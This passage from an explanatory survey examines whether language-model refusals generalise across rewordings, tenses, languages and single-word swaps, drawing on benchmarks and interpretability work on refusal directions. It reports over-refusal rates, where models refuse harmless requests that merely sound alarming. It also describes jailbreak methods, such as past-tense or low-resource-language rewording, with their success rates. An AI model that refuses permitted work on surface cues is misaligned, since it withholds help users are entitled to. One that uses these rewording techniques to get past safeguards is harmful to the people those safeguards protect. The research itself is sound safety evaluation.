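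Even here, the data cannot be the same for every method, because one needs written reasoning and another needs rejected answers. Researchers can control the data more tightly when they keep the method and change only what it rewards. In a 2026 experiment, OpenAI added a small amount of data rewarding beneficial traits to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning mixture. It compared the resulting model with others that had the same starting point and the same amount of reinforcement learning, and reported that the improvement extended beyond the added data. The experiment concerned good conduct in general, so it does not show whether a model that learns to refuse a request in one wording will also refuse it in another.

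## Rewording tests: the same harmful request in other words

A rewording test changes only the wording of a harmful request, so a consistent difference in compliance rates should come from that change. If a model refuses a direct request but answers a reworded version, its refusal did not generalise to the new wording. Refusal of both versions is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned something general about harm or its developer may have trained it on both wordings.

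The reworded request also has to be for the same thing as the original. Suppose a researcher turns an instruction to explain how to bake bread into a question about how people baked it a century ago. A recipe would answer both, while a paragraph about village ovens would answer only the question. Researchers either check each rewording against the original or judge every answer against the original request. The tests produce thousands of answers, so the judge is usually another language model.

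### Five wordings of 370 requests

Most safety benchmarks use a single wording for each request, normally a plain English instruction. To measure what this misses, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 requests from two public collections, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and other violent wrongdoing. They prepared four rewordings of each:

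- a paraphrase, which translation software produced by translating the request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back
- a translation into Chinese
- a mixed version, with Chinese noun phrases in an English sentence
- an indirect version, which puts the request as an indirect or hypothetical question

Every model received the same text. In some earlier studies, the model being tested had to translate or rephrase the request itself, so the results mixed its ability to reword with its willingness to help. Chat models, unlike translation software, also tend to refuse to reword harmful requests. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the indirect versions, which were the only ones that needed a language model.

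The researchers sent the resulting 1,850 prompts to five models and limited each answer to 256 tokens. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely token at every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer had no model in the test, judged whether each answer refused and whether it contained usable harmful content. It also judged that 92% of the paraphrases and 94% of the translations and mixed versions kept the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect versions did. Some indirect versions had softened the request into an abstract question.

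These are the shares of requests that got usable harmful help:

| Model | Standard wording | Worst single wording | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

No rewording was consistently riskier than the standard wording. Each rewording was compared with the standard wording in each model, and six of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the six were decreases in unsafe answers. The only increase was for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where 24 requests went from a safe answer to an unsafe one and 2 went the other way. In most comparisons, few requests changed between safe and unsafe answers, so the study could have missed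 smaller effects.

However, the requests that got unsafe answers varied with the wording. Between 5% and 13% of all requests got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one rewording. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this happened with 48 of the 370 requests, so the standard wording alone would have revealed only about half of the requests it answered unsafely in at least one wording.

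Five tries will always find at least as many failures as one, and random variation between answers could account for the extra failures. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times. The repeats revealed no new unsafe answers for any of the 370 requests, even though almost all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in their text. The extra failures in these two models therefore come from the wording. The researchers did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest gap.

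The failures also overlap a good deal. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to between 4.3% and 7.0% of requests in each wording. If failures in different wordings were independent, about 26% of requests would have failed at least once, but only 12.4% did. Some requests evidently fail in several wordings, while for others the outcome depends on the wording. Changes of meaning explain little of this variation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, excluding rewordings that had lost the original intent lowered the share of requests that failed at least once only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

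Some of the decreases are not entirely reassuring. When the requests were in Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe help with 7.8% of them, about half its rate in the standard wording, but it also refused fewer, 59% compared with 71%. A third of its Chinese answers therefore neither refused nor gave usable harmful help. The 256-token limit may have cut some of these answers off before they gave any.

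The study covers only English and Chinese, and three of its four rewordings came from the same translation software. The models also refused some reworded harmless requests that they had answered in the original wording, so part of the effect may be general instability rather than a weakness specific to refusals.

### How reliable the judges are

To check the judge, one person labelled 185 of the answers without seeing its verdicts. GPT-4o also judged a sample of 250. The two models agreed on 95.2% of that sample, which sounds better than it is, because both considered more than 90% of the answers safe. One marked 21 answers as unsafe and the other 19. Two judges who marked that many at random would still agree 85.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

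κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ is (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures also imply that both models marked the same 14 answers as unsafe and disagreed about 12 others. The overall compliance rate hardly depended on which model was the judge, but the verdict on a particular answer often did. Agreement between Claude and the human labeller was higher, at 0.86, and almost as high for Chinese answers as for English ones.

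*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found the same weak point when it used two open models to judge answers from 21 models. Their verdicts matched closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. A refusal is usually easy to recognise, but whether an answer counts as harmful help depends on how much detail the judge considers useful.

The largest comparison of judges is in the benchmark paper *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), for which the researchers labelled 7,040 answers by hand. Searching for typical refusal phrases gave a kappa of only 0.37 against these labels, since a model can apologise and then help anyway, or begin with "Sure" and provide nothing. GPT-4o reached 0.79. A much smaller Mistral model, fine-tuned on 2,640 of the human labels, reached 0.81 and took about ten seconds to judge a full set of answers. The Perspective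 API, which had scored InstructGPT's toxicity, reached only 0.01, since a polite answer can still help somebody commit a crime.

### SORRY-Bench: more topics and more ways of asking

Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench because earlier collections had many requests about fraud and few about self-harm. It has 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories, all written as commands. They then changed each instruction in 20 ways. Six changes concern writing style, such as slang or misspellings, and five are translations. The other nine use persuasion or encodings, which are closer to deliberate attacks than to ordinary variation in how people write.

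With the original wording, compliance varied widely among the 56 models. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 complied with fewer than 10% of the instructions, GPT-4o with 30%, and eight models with more than half. Newer versions were not always stricter. Compliance rose from 12% to 35% between the second and third generations of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while it fell from 33% to 7% in Google's Gemini models.

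These figures partly reflect what developers wanted their models to refuse. The benchmark includes requests for legal advice, which most models answered, and requests involving harassment and crimes against children, which most refused. This mix helps explain why GPT-4o complied with 30% of direct requests here but only 5.4% in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Xie and colleagues also counted any substantial assistance as compliance, even if it came with a warning. Comparing compliance rates across studies is therefore much less useful than comparing wordings within one study.

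Xie and colleagues tested the 20 changes on eight models. Technical vocabulary raised compliance in all of them, by 8 to 19 percentage points. The effects of other changes varied by model. Slang raised compliance by 12 points in GPT-4o and lowered it by 11 in a small Mistral model. Turning the instruction into a question made little difference to the newer models and lowered compliance by 8 to 13 points in three others. So a style that weakens refusals in one model can strengthen them in another, much as Zhou and colleagues found with their rewordings.

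The benchmark's published scores cover models up to 2024, but its instructions are still in use. The dataset page *sorry bench 202503* offers a version from March 2025. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, on 132 of the prompts as part of a study of how models refuse. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to give psychologically informed refusals, and the trained model's compliance on SORRY-Bench was close to zero. The scoring excluded 37 of the 440 instructions because they also appeared in the training data. Such overlap is a growing problem for any public benchmark, since a model can do well on familiar requests without learning to refuse in a way that generalises.

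### Past and future tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports the best-known rewording result, which comes from a very small change. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 57% of the requests after a single past-tense attempt. When each request was tried up to 20 times, with a new rewording each time, GPT-4o complied at least once for 88% of the requests.

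The comparison between 1% and 57% is the best measure of the effect of wording, because making 20 attempts would raise the rate even if wording had no effect. The table gives the results for 20 attempts. The direct-request and future-tense figures come from the GPT-4 judge.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 70B judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
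| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

The two judges' results for past-tense requests differ by 18 to 28 points. The Llama judge's instructions required specific details, so it probably rejected some general historical answers that GPT-4 had accepted. Both judges compared the answers with the original request, which should have excluded answers that were only about history. According to both judges, the models refused far less reliably when requests were in the past tense.

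Llama-3 8B did best, but its result reflects both its training and a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) that told it to avoid harmful content.

The o1-preview result bears on OpenAI's argument that deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about a written policy, helps them in unfamiliar cases. In many successful attempts, o1-preview acknowledged in its reasoning summary that the request might be harmful, but answered anyway because the question was historical. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that its answers were often less specific than those of other models, so reasoning may have limited the harm more than the compliance rate suggests. OpenAI's separate filter for the o1 models blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

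The future tense was less effective than the past tense in every model, though still much more effective than a direct request in most. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harmful requests in the training data may more often concern the future or hypothetical events than the past, or that models treat historical questions as more innocent. They could not check the first explanation because the developers had not published the data. They found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could learn to refuse past-tense requests when its fine-tuning data included examples of them.

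### What repeated attempts measure

The figures for one attempt and for 20 also show how much the requests differ. Suppose GPT-4o had the same independent 57% chance of answering every request on every attempt. The chance that a request would survive 20 attempts would then be

(1 − 0.57)²⁰ = 0.43²⁰ ≈ 0.00000005,

or about one in 20 million. Practically all 100 requests would have succeeded, and most of them within three attempts. In fact 12 never did, so the chance of an answer must vary from one request to another.

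A model that never answers 12 of the requests and answers each of the other 88 about 65% of the time would produce both figures, 57% on the first attempt and 88% after 20. But its rate would level off after about five attempts, and in the experiments the rate often kept rising until about the tenth, so there were probably also some requests that the models answered only occasionally.

For most models, rewording requests in the past tense worked almost every time on hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think these last three kinds of request contain more obvious warning words, which remain when the tense changes. The method also tended to fail on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event.

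Repeated attempts also magnify a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marked 2% of safe answers as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to have complied with 33% of the requests after 20 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁰). The low rates for direct requests do not rule this out, because a plain refusal is easier to judge than a long historical account. Counting any success is still reasonable when the concern is misuse, since a determined user can try again, but the single-attempt rate is easier to interpret as a measure of generalisation.

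### Is it the tense or the question?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's rewordings put commands into the past tense and also turned them into questions. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes in *Mood Matters*. They wrote 100 requests of the same kind in eight grammatical forms, including commands, questions in three tenses and conditional sentences, and tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every form got ten attempts.

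The researchers found that turning a command into a present-tense question raised compliance and that using the past tense raised it further. Gemma-2 2B, a smaller Google model that they examined in more detail, gave no harmful answers to the 100 commands. When the requests were reworded as questions, it gave harmful answers to 11 in the present tense, 12 in the future tense and 17 in the past tense. Most of the increase in this model therefore came from asking a question, and the six-request difference between past and present is too small to say much about tense.

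The conditional form produced the highest compliance rate in all 16 models. The rate was between 15 points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B) higher than for commands. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, since this difference was greater for the larger version in three of the eight model families.

This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that no wording was riskier in every model and that indirect wordings sometimes reduced harmful help. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Zhou and colleagues tested mostly large commercial models, once per wording and at a temperature of 0, whereas Klerings and colleagues tested open models and counted a wording as successful if any of ten attempts worked. Zhou and colleagues also had a judge assess whether each rewording kept the original intent, while Klerings and colleagues inspected samples by hand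 for correct grammar. The automated judge used by Klerings and colleagues probably did not overcount compliance, since in nine of its ten disagreements with human labels, it labelled a response a refusal and the person labelled it compliance.

SORRY-Bench's result for questions is harder to reconcile, because phrasing requests as questions made little difference there or lowered compliance. It used one attempt per instruction, a broader set of topics and a different standard for compliance. A question that a model answers only occasionally is much more likely to count as a failure to refuse if it is tried ten times. This could account for part of the difference, but nobody has run both designs on the same models.

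### Newer models

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, repeated the tense comparison on leading models from late 2025. They wrote 60 requests about harms relevant to Nigeria, including local fraud schemes, homemade firearms, exam cheating and tampering with electricity meters. Each model got one attempt per version. These are the shares of unsafe answers in English:

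| Model | Present tense | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 83% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 92% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 85% | 43% |

Putting harmful requests in the past tense still weakened refusals in all three models, most of all in GPT-5.1. The future tense no longer did, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave more cautious responses to future-tense requests than to present-tense ones.

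The high rates in the first column make the study hard to compare with the earlier one, in which models refused almost every direct request. Some requests in the later study, such as those about cheating in exams, are less serious, and developers may not have wanted their models to refuse them all. The automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also applied a strict definition of safety. Human experts agreed with 87% of its verdicts in a sample of 270. In a separate check, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers as safe and GPT-4o rated 18% as safe, although the two judges gave identical rates for Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore have favoured a model from its own family.

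However, *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026) reports a smaller test in which two small models from the GPT-5 family refused all 50 requests in a historical framing that GPT-4o models had answered more than half the time. Their refusals mentioned the framing, which suggests that OpenAI had trained them on something similar. Refusing requests in a wording that has become well known is therefore weak evidence that refusals now generalise better.

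### Refusal in other languages

InstructGPT followed some French instructions after fine-tuning almost entirely in English. If refusals generalise similarly, training in English should also lead a model to refuse harmful requests in other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two studies from 2024 as support. Dang and colleagues found that the benefits of RLHF carry over from English to other languages. Li, Yong and Bach found the same for preference training that reduces toxic text, although producing less toxic text is not quite the same as refusing a request.

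Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer a hypothesis, which they did not test, for why refusals transfer between languages but not between tenses. They suggest that a model represents a sentence and its translation similarly, so what it learns in one language applies in others, but that it must represent past and present tense differently because they mean different things.

There is also evidence of weak transfer, especially to low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Yong, Bach and Cristina Menghini had reported in 2023 that translating harmful requests into such languages got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time. In SORRY-Bench, the effect of translation depended heavily on the model. The table gives each model's compliance rate in English and the change, in percentage points, after translation. Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi are the low-resource languages.

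| Model | English | Chinese | French | Malayalam | Tamil | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +3 | +7 | −58 | −49 | −28 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +13 | +8 | +55 | +56 | +60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +7 | +5 | +21 | +22 | +20 |
| Llama-3 70B | 35% | +4 | +8 | +26 | +34 | +22 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | +2 | +2 | −4 | +1 | 0 |

Mistral 7B was counted as refusing much more often in Malayalam than in English, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its poor command of Malayalam. Any answer that provides no real help counts as a refusal, even if the model did not understand the question. Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3 70B understood these languages well enough to help, and refused much less often in them than in English. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the models' capabilities had generalised further than their refusals.

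GPT-4o was almost equally strict in every language. Its English refusals may have transferred unusually well, or OpenAI may have trained it to refuse in these languages directly. A test of the finished model cannot distinguish these explanations, so the improvement since GPT-4 does not show that transfer between languages has become stronger.

Said and Sani's results for Hausa, a West African language, suggest that the problem has become less uniform. Native speakers wrote the Hausa requests, which avoids machine-translation errors. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 38% of the direct requests in English and 70% in Hausa. For requests in the past tense, the rates were 83% and 85%. Across all the versions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 63% of requests in English and 55% in Hausa. Said and Sani suggest that uncertainty about the language made it more likely to refuse, but with 240 prompts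 in each language, the difference could be due to chance.

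## What sets off a refusal: word swaps and measurements inside the model

Rewording a request usually changes its vocabulary, its grammar and sometimes its meaning, so a drop in refusals does not show which of these the refusals depended on. To find out, researchers have changed single words without changing what the request asks for, changed the request while keeping the topic the same, and measured a network's internal activity as it processes a prompt. Much of this work uses harmless requests, because actual harm cannot be the reason a model refuses them.

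### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A model that refuses to tell a photographer how to shoot a child in low light is probably reacting to the words, since the photographer wants advice on exposure. Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote the XSTest benchmark by hand in 2023 to measure such refusals. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

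In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues extended the idea to about 80,000 prompts in OR-Bench. Most later studies use its hard subset of 1,319 harmless prompts that look toxic and a companion set of 655 harmful prompts. OR-Bench distinguishes direct refusals from indirect ones, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both as over-refusal.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent these and other public benchmarks to six commercial models in August 2026, once per prompt. An answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts, and StrongREJECT contains harmful ones. These are the shares of prompts that each model refused:

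| Model | XSTest, safe prompts | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

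XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between these models. It has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on its prompts or similar ones. The higher refusal rates on FalseReject suggest that over-refusal persists.

Still, the table shows that these models don't simply refuse whatever sounds dangerous. Gemini 3 Flash refused 95% of the harmful prompts but only 7% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, which also look toxic.

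The figures cover only refusals that the models wrote themselves. Anthropic also runs a separate classifier, which blocked another 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts sent to Opus 5. The classifier therefore blocked about three quarters of the harmless requests in this set that went unanswered. A study that counted every unanswered prompt as a refusal would have attributed those blocks to the model.

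### Replacing one word

In *Which Words a Model Fears* (November 2026), Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita measured how much a single word contributes to a refusal. They took harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset that a model had refused, and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. In an invented example, "attack" might become "pressure" in a question about how to attack an opponent's king in chess.

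The researchers tested eight open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters and sampled ten answers to each version of a prompt. The swap lowered the refusal rate in all eight, by between 3 percentage points (Llama-3.2-3B) and 28 (Qwen3.5-4B). Llama could not improve much, since it refused only 13% of the harmless prompts in a related run.

As a control, the researchers replaced a neutral word in the same prompts with a synonym. This changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points in any model, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The main result was therefore not caused simply by editing the prompt. It was also not caused by selecting refused prompts, some of which a model might have answered on another attempt anyway, because that would have lowered refusals in the control too.

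A harder problem is that the alarming word may carry part of the request's meaning. The language model that proposed the synonyms had to preserve the meaning, and two other models checked whether it had. When the alarming word was replaced, GPT-6 Luna accepted 61% of the edited prompts as the same request and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79%. For neutral swaps, the figures were 86% and 97%. When the researchers kept only the pairs that both models accepted, replacing the alarming word lowered the refusal rate by 2 to 16 percentage points.

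The smaller range is the better estimate of the effect of wording alone, and it suggests that part of the original drop came from edits that changed the request. It could be slightly too low, because the most alarming words are probably the hardest to replace without changing the meaning, so the filter may have removed many of the prompts where wording mattered most. No human annotators checked the synonyms.

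The researchers deleted each word in turn, measured how much the deletion changed the model's internal activity, and replaced the word with the largest effect. The figures therefore show the effect of replacing the most influential word in each prompt, not a typical one. The choice of synonym mattered much less. In a second version of the experiment, a randomly chosen harmless synonym lowered refusals by 4 to 24 points, and choosing the best synonym lowered them by only another 2 to 8.

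Adding a word can have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues appended an unrelated word associated with harm to 130 prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. In a separate chat, the larger models could often pick out the word that did not belong, but adding it still made them refuse more often.

Another of their experiments suggests that an extra word can change what the model is responding to, even if a human reader would ignore it, so this may not be a reaction to vocabulary alone. They appended sexual terms, slurs and similar words to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, and refusals rose by 37 points compared with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model's answer treated the added word as part of the request.

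The same kind of swap lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points, but the share of harmful answers rose by at most 4 points. In about a quarter of the harmful prompts, the alarming word had no synonym without an association with harm. The word and the harm cannot be separated in such requests, so a model trained on them could learn to rely on either.

### Clusters of paraphrases

A word swap compares two versions of a prompt. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) used larger groups of paraphrases to test whether a model answers one phrasing of a harmless request and refuses another. They sampled 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two other collections and generated five paraphrases of each, producing a collection of about 10,000 prompts called ParaGuard.

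A paraphrase had to pass three automatic checks. Its similarity to the original, measured by comparing vector representations of the two sentences, had to be at least 0.60 out of a maximum of 1. The two texts could not share too many characters, which ruled out trivial edits. The combined risk score from three classifiers, covering toxicity, hate speech and general safety, had to fall between 0.30 and 0.70, which excluded prompts that looked clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

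The researchers sent the prompts to nine models at a temperature of 0. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They then calculated how differently the model processed the refused prompt and its answered neighbours, using a weighted sum:

score = 0.4 × difference in token representations + 0.1 × difference in token probabilities + 0.5 × difference in perplexity.

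Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to the model. A score of at least 0.75 counted as a severe case of confusion, by which the researchers mean a refusal that contradicts the model's treatment of similar prompts. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Prompts refused | Average score of refused prompts | Refusals scoring at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
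| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused the same share of prompts, but about 100 times as many of Mistral's refusals passed the cut-off. Anonto and colleagues conclude that models with the same refusal rate can differ greatly in consistency.

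The last column probably exaggerates how much the models differ, and it does not measure the share of clusters in which a model answered one version and refused another. The models' average scores range from 0.67 to 0.754, and each model's scores vary little. A cut-off of 0.75 therefore splits Llama's refusals in half and excludes almost all of Qwen's, although their averages differ by only 0.08. The score also rises when the answered neighbours are less like the refused prompt, which could mean that the model was responding to a real difference. The neighbours can come from other clusters, and prompts with a similarity of 0.60 can differ in intent.

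Anonto and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", a method that had done poorly in SORRY-Bench's comparison of judges. When Jordan used a similar search on GPT-5 mini, it counted 32.8% of answers as refusals, while two judges agreed on only 20.9%.

ParaGuard directly compares alarming and milder wording. Among paraphrases that were close in meaning to the original but shared few characters with it, Mistral 7B refused 9.8% of the 183 with high risk scores and 6.4% of the 171 with low ones, or about 18 refusals against 11. Chance could easily produce that gap. Zhang and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that vocabulary matters, because they swapped one word at a time and had a control.

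### Changing what the request asks for

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) ran a pre-registered test that varied real harm and alarming words independently. Kwon found that refusals depended mainly on whether the request was harmful, although alarming words also caused some refusals of harmless prompts.

Jordan changed what requests asked for while keeping their topics the same. The original prompts came from benign and controversial collections, and a model had refused each one on some attempts and answered it on others. They asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan had a model rewrite 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, then sent each rewritten prompt four times. For 263 of the rewritten prompts, the model never refused.

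The models had sometimes answered the originals too, so some of the new versions would have got four answers by chance. Jordan calculated from the original refusal rates that this would happen in about 29 of the 265 cases if rewriting made no difference. The actual number was 263, which is far too many to be chance.

The change in what was requested may not have caused the whole effect. Some of it could come from vocabulary, since a request for an explanation also uses different words from a request for instructions. Jordan did not test paraphrases that asked for the original product in new words. The result does fit the safe-completion training that OpenAI introduced in 2025, which rewards general information and penalises operational detail.

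In a related test, Jordan changed only who would benefit from a request. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 75% of the versions that would help other people and 77% of those that would help only the user. Any true difference is probably smaller than about 11 percentage points. In this test, refusals depended much more on what the model would have to produce than on the stated purpose.

These findings are compatible with the word-swap results. Zhang and colleagues used harmless prompts that models refuse, and Jordan used prompts that models refuse only sometimes, so both studied requests near the boundary, where small changes have the largest effects. Most likely, the content of a request influences refusal more than its wording does, but alarming words can tip a borderline case into refusal. If refusal depends partly on vocabulary, it would also be less reliable when a harmful request is reworded without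 its usual terms.

### How researchers estimate a refusal direction

Experiments on behaviour use only the model's inputs and outputs. With an open model, researchers can also record the activations that each layer computes for each token. The activations for one token at one layer are a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Prompts that the network processes similarly tend to give nearby points.

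Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction in this space is closely tied to refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) gives a simple recipe for estimating it. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

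r = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖.

Here m₁ is the average activation for harmful prompts and m₀ the average for harmless ones. Dividing their difference by its length gives a direction, r, of length 1. A new prompt's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the corresponding number in r, and gives the prompt's position along that direction.

Suppose a network had only two numbers per token, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (2, −2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average then scores 4.6 and the harmless one −0.4. A new prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, which is closer to the harmful average.

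Arditi and colleagues also added the direction to a model's activations while it processed harmless instructions, and the model refused them. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone, because it shows that changing the activations along that direction can produce a refusal.

The recipe nevertheless does not establish that the "refusal direction" represents refusal specifically. The two groups of prompts differ in whether the model refuses them, but also in how harmful they are and which words they contain. The difference between the averages could reflect any of these.

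Zhang and colleagues used a tighter comparison to isolate the effect of words. They took 96 prompts and appended either a harm word or a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" or "garden", using 24 such pairs. For each prompt p and word pair w, they subtracted the activations with the neutral word from those with the harm word, and split the difference D into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w).

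μ is common to all prompts and words, A depends on the prompt, B on the word, and I on the combination of the two. Subtraction removes whatever the two versions share, including the effect of appending a word at all. In Qwen3.5-4B, μ was twice as large as B, so different harm words shift the network's activity in much the same way.

Adding this common shift to the activations raised refusals by 4 to 39 points across the eight models. Adding random shifts of the same size changed them by at most 2 points, so the effect does not come just from disturbing the network. A word in a prompt can therefore affect refusal through a specific change in the activations.

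However, by the time the network begins its answer, the score along this direction depends on the whole sentence, not just on alarming words. In XSTest, the most alarming word is often "kill" in both the safe and the unsafe prompts, yet the direction still separated the two groups well. Its AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, was at least 94%, compared with 50% for guessing.

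### Measuring harm and refusal separately

Models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so most data cannot show whether a measurement tracks harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the exceptions, where a model answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one.

They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which includes a few formatting tokens added after the user's text. At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts that the model answered lay close to other harmful prompts, so the grouping followed harm. At the end of the input, they lay close to harmless prompts that the model answered, so the grouping followed whether the model was about to refuse. Harmless prompts that the model refused lay close to other harmless prompts at the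 end of the instruction and close to refused harmful prompts at the end of the input.

Zhao and colleagues then estimated one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make the model refuse, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would have different effects. They gave the model an instruction, such as making a cake, and asked it to reply "Certainly" if the instruction could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For the cake, the model replied "No". It changed its reply to "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but still usually replied "No" when they added the refusal direction. When they asked about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct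 "Certainly" to "No". If that direction represented harm, it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

A reader of the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the "refusal" direction may mainly produce words with a negative meaning, and said it was an open question whether models represent the idea of declining at all. This casts more doubt on the label "refusal" than on the finding that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things.

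Work in 2026 has supported the separation but complicated it. *HARC* (2026) found that the similarity between the two directions varies from layer to layer, and that the general structure is the same in five model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open reasoning model. It also examined which internal signal refusals depend on in four models. In two models the signal was harm, though only one of those results came from an intervention and the other was a correlation. In a third, refusals followed a broader signal of moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear. Whether refusals depend on harm may therefore vary between models.

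*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 pretrained models with their instruction-trained versions. Harmfulness could already be detected inside the pretrained models, while the trained versions had stronger internal activity that promotes refusal on harmful prompts. This suggests that refusal training largely connects an existing signal to a new response. If GPT-3 was similar, InstructGPT may have had a usable signal of harm even when it gave advice on shoplifting, but outside researchers cannot check this because OpenAI has not released the model.

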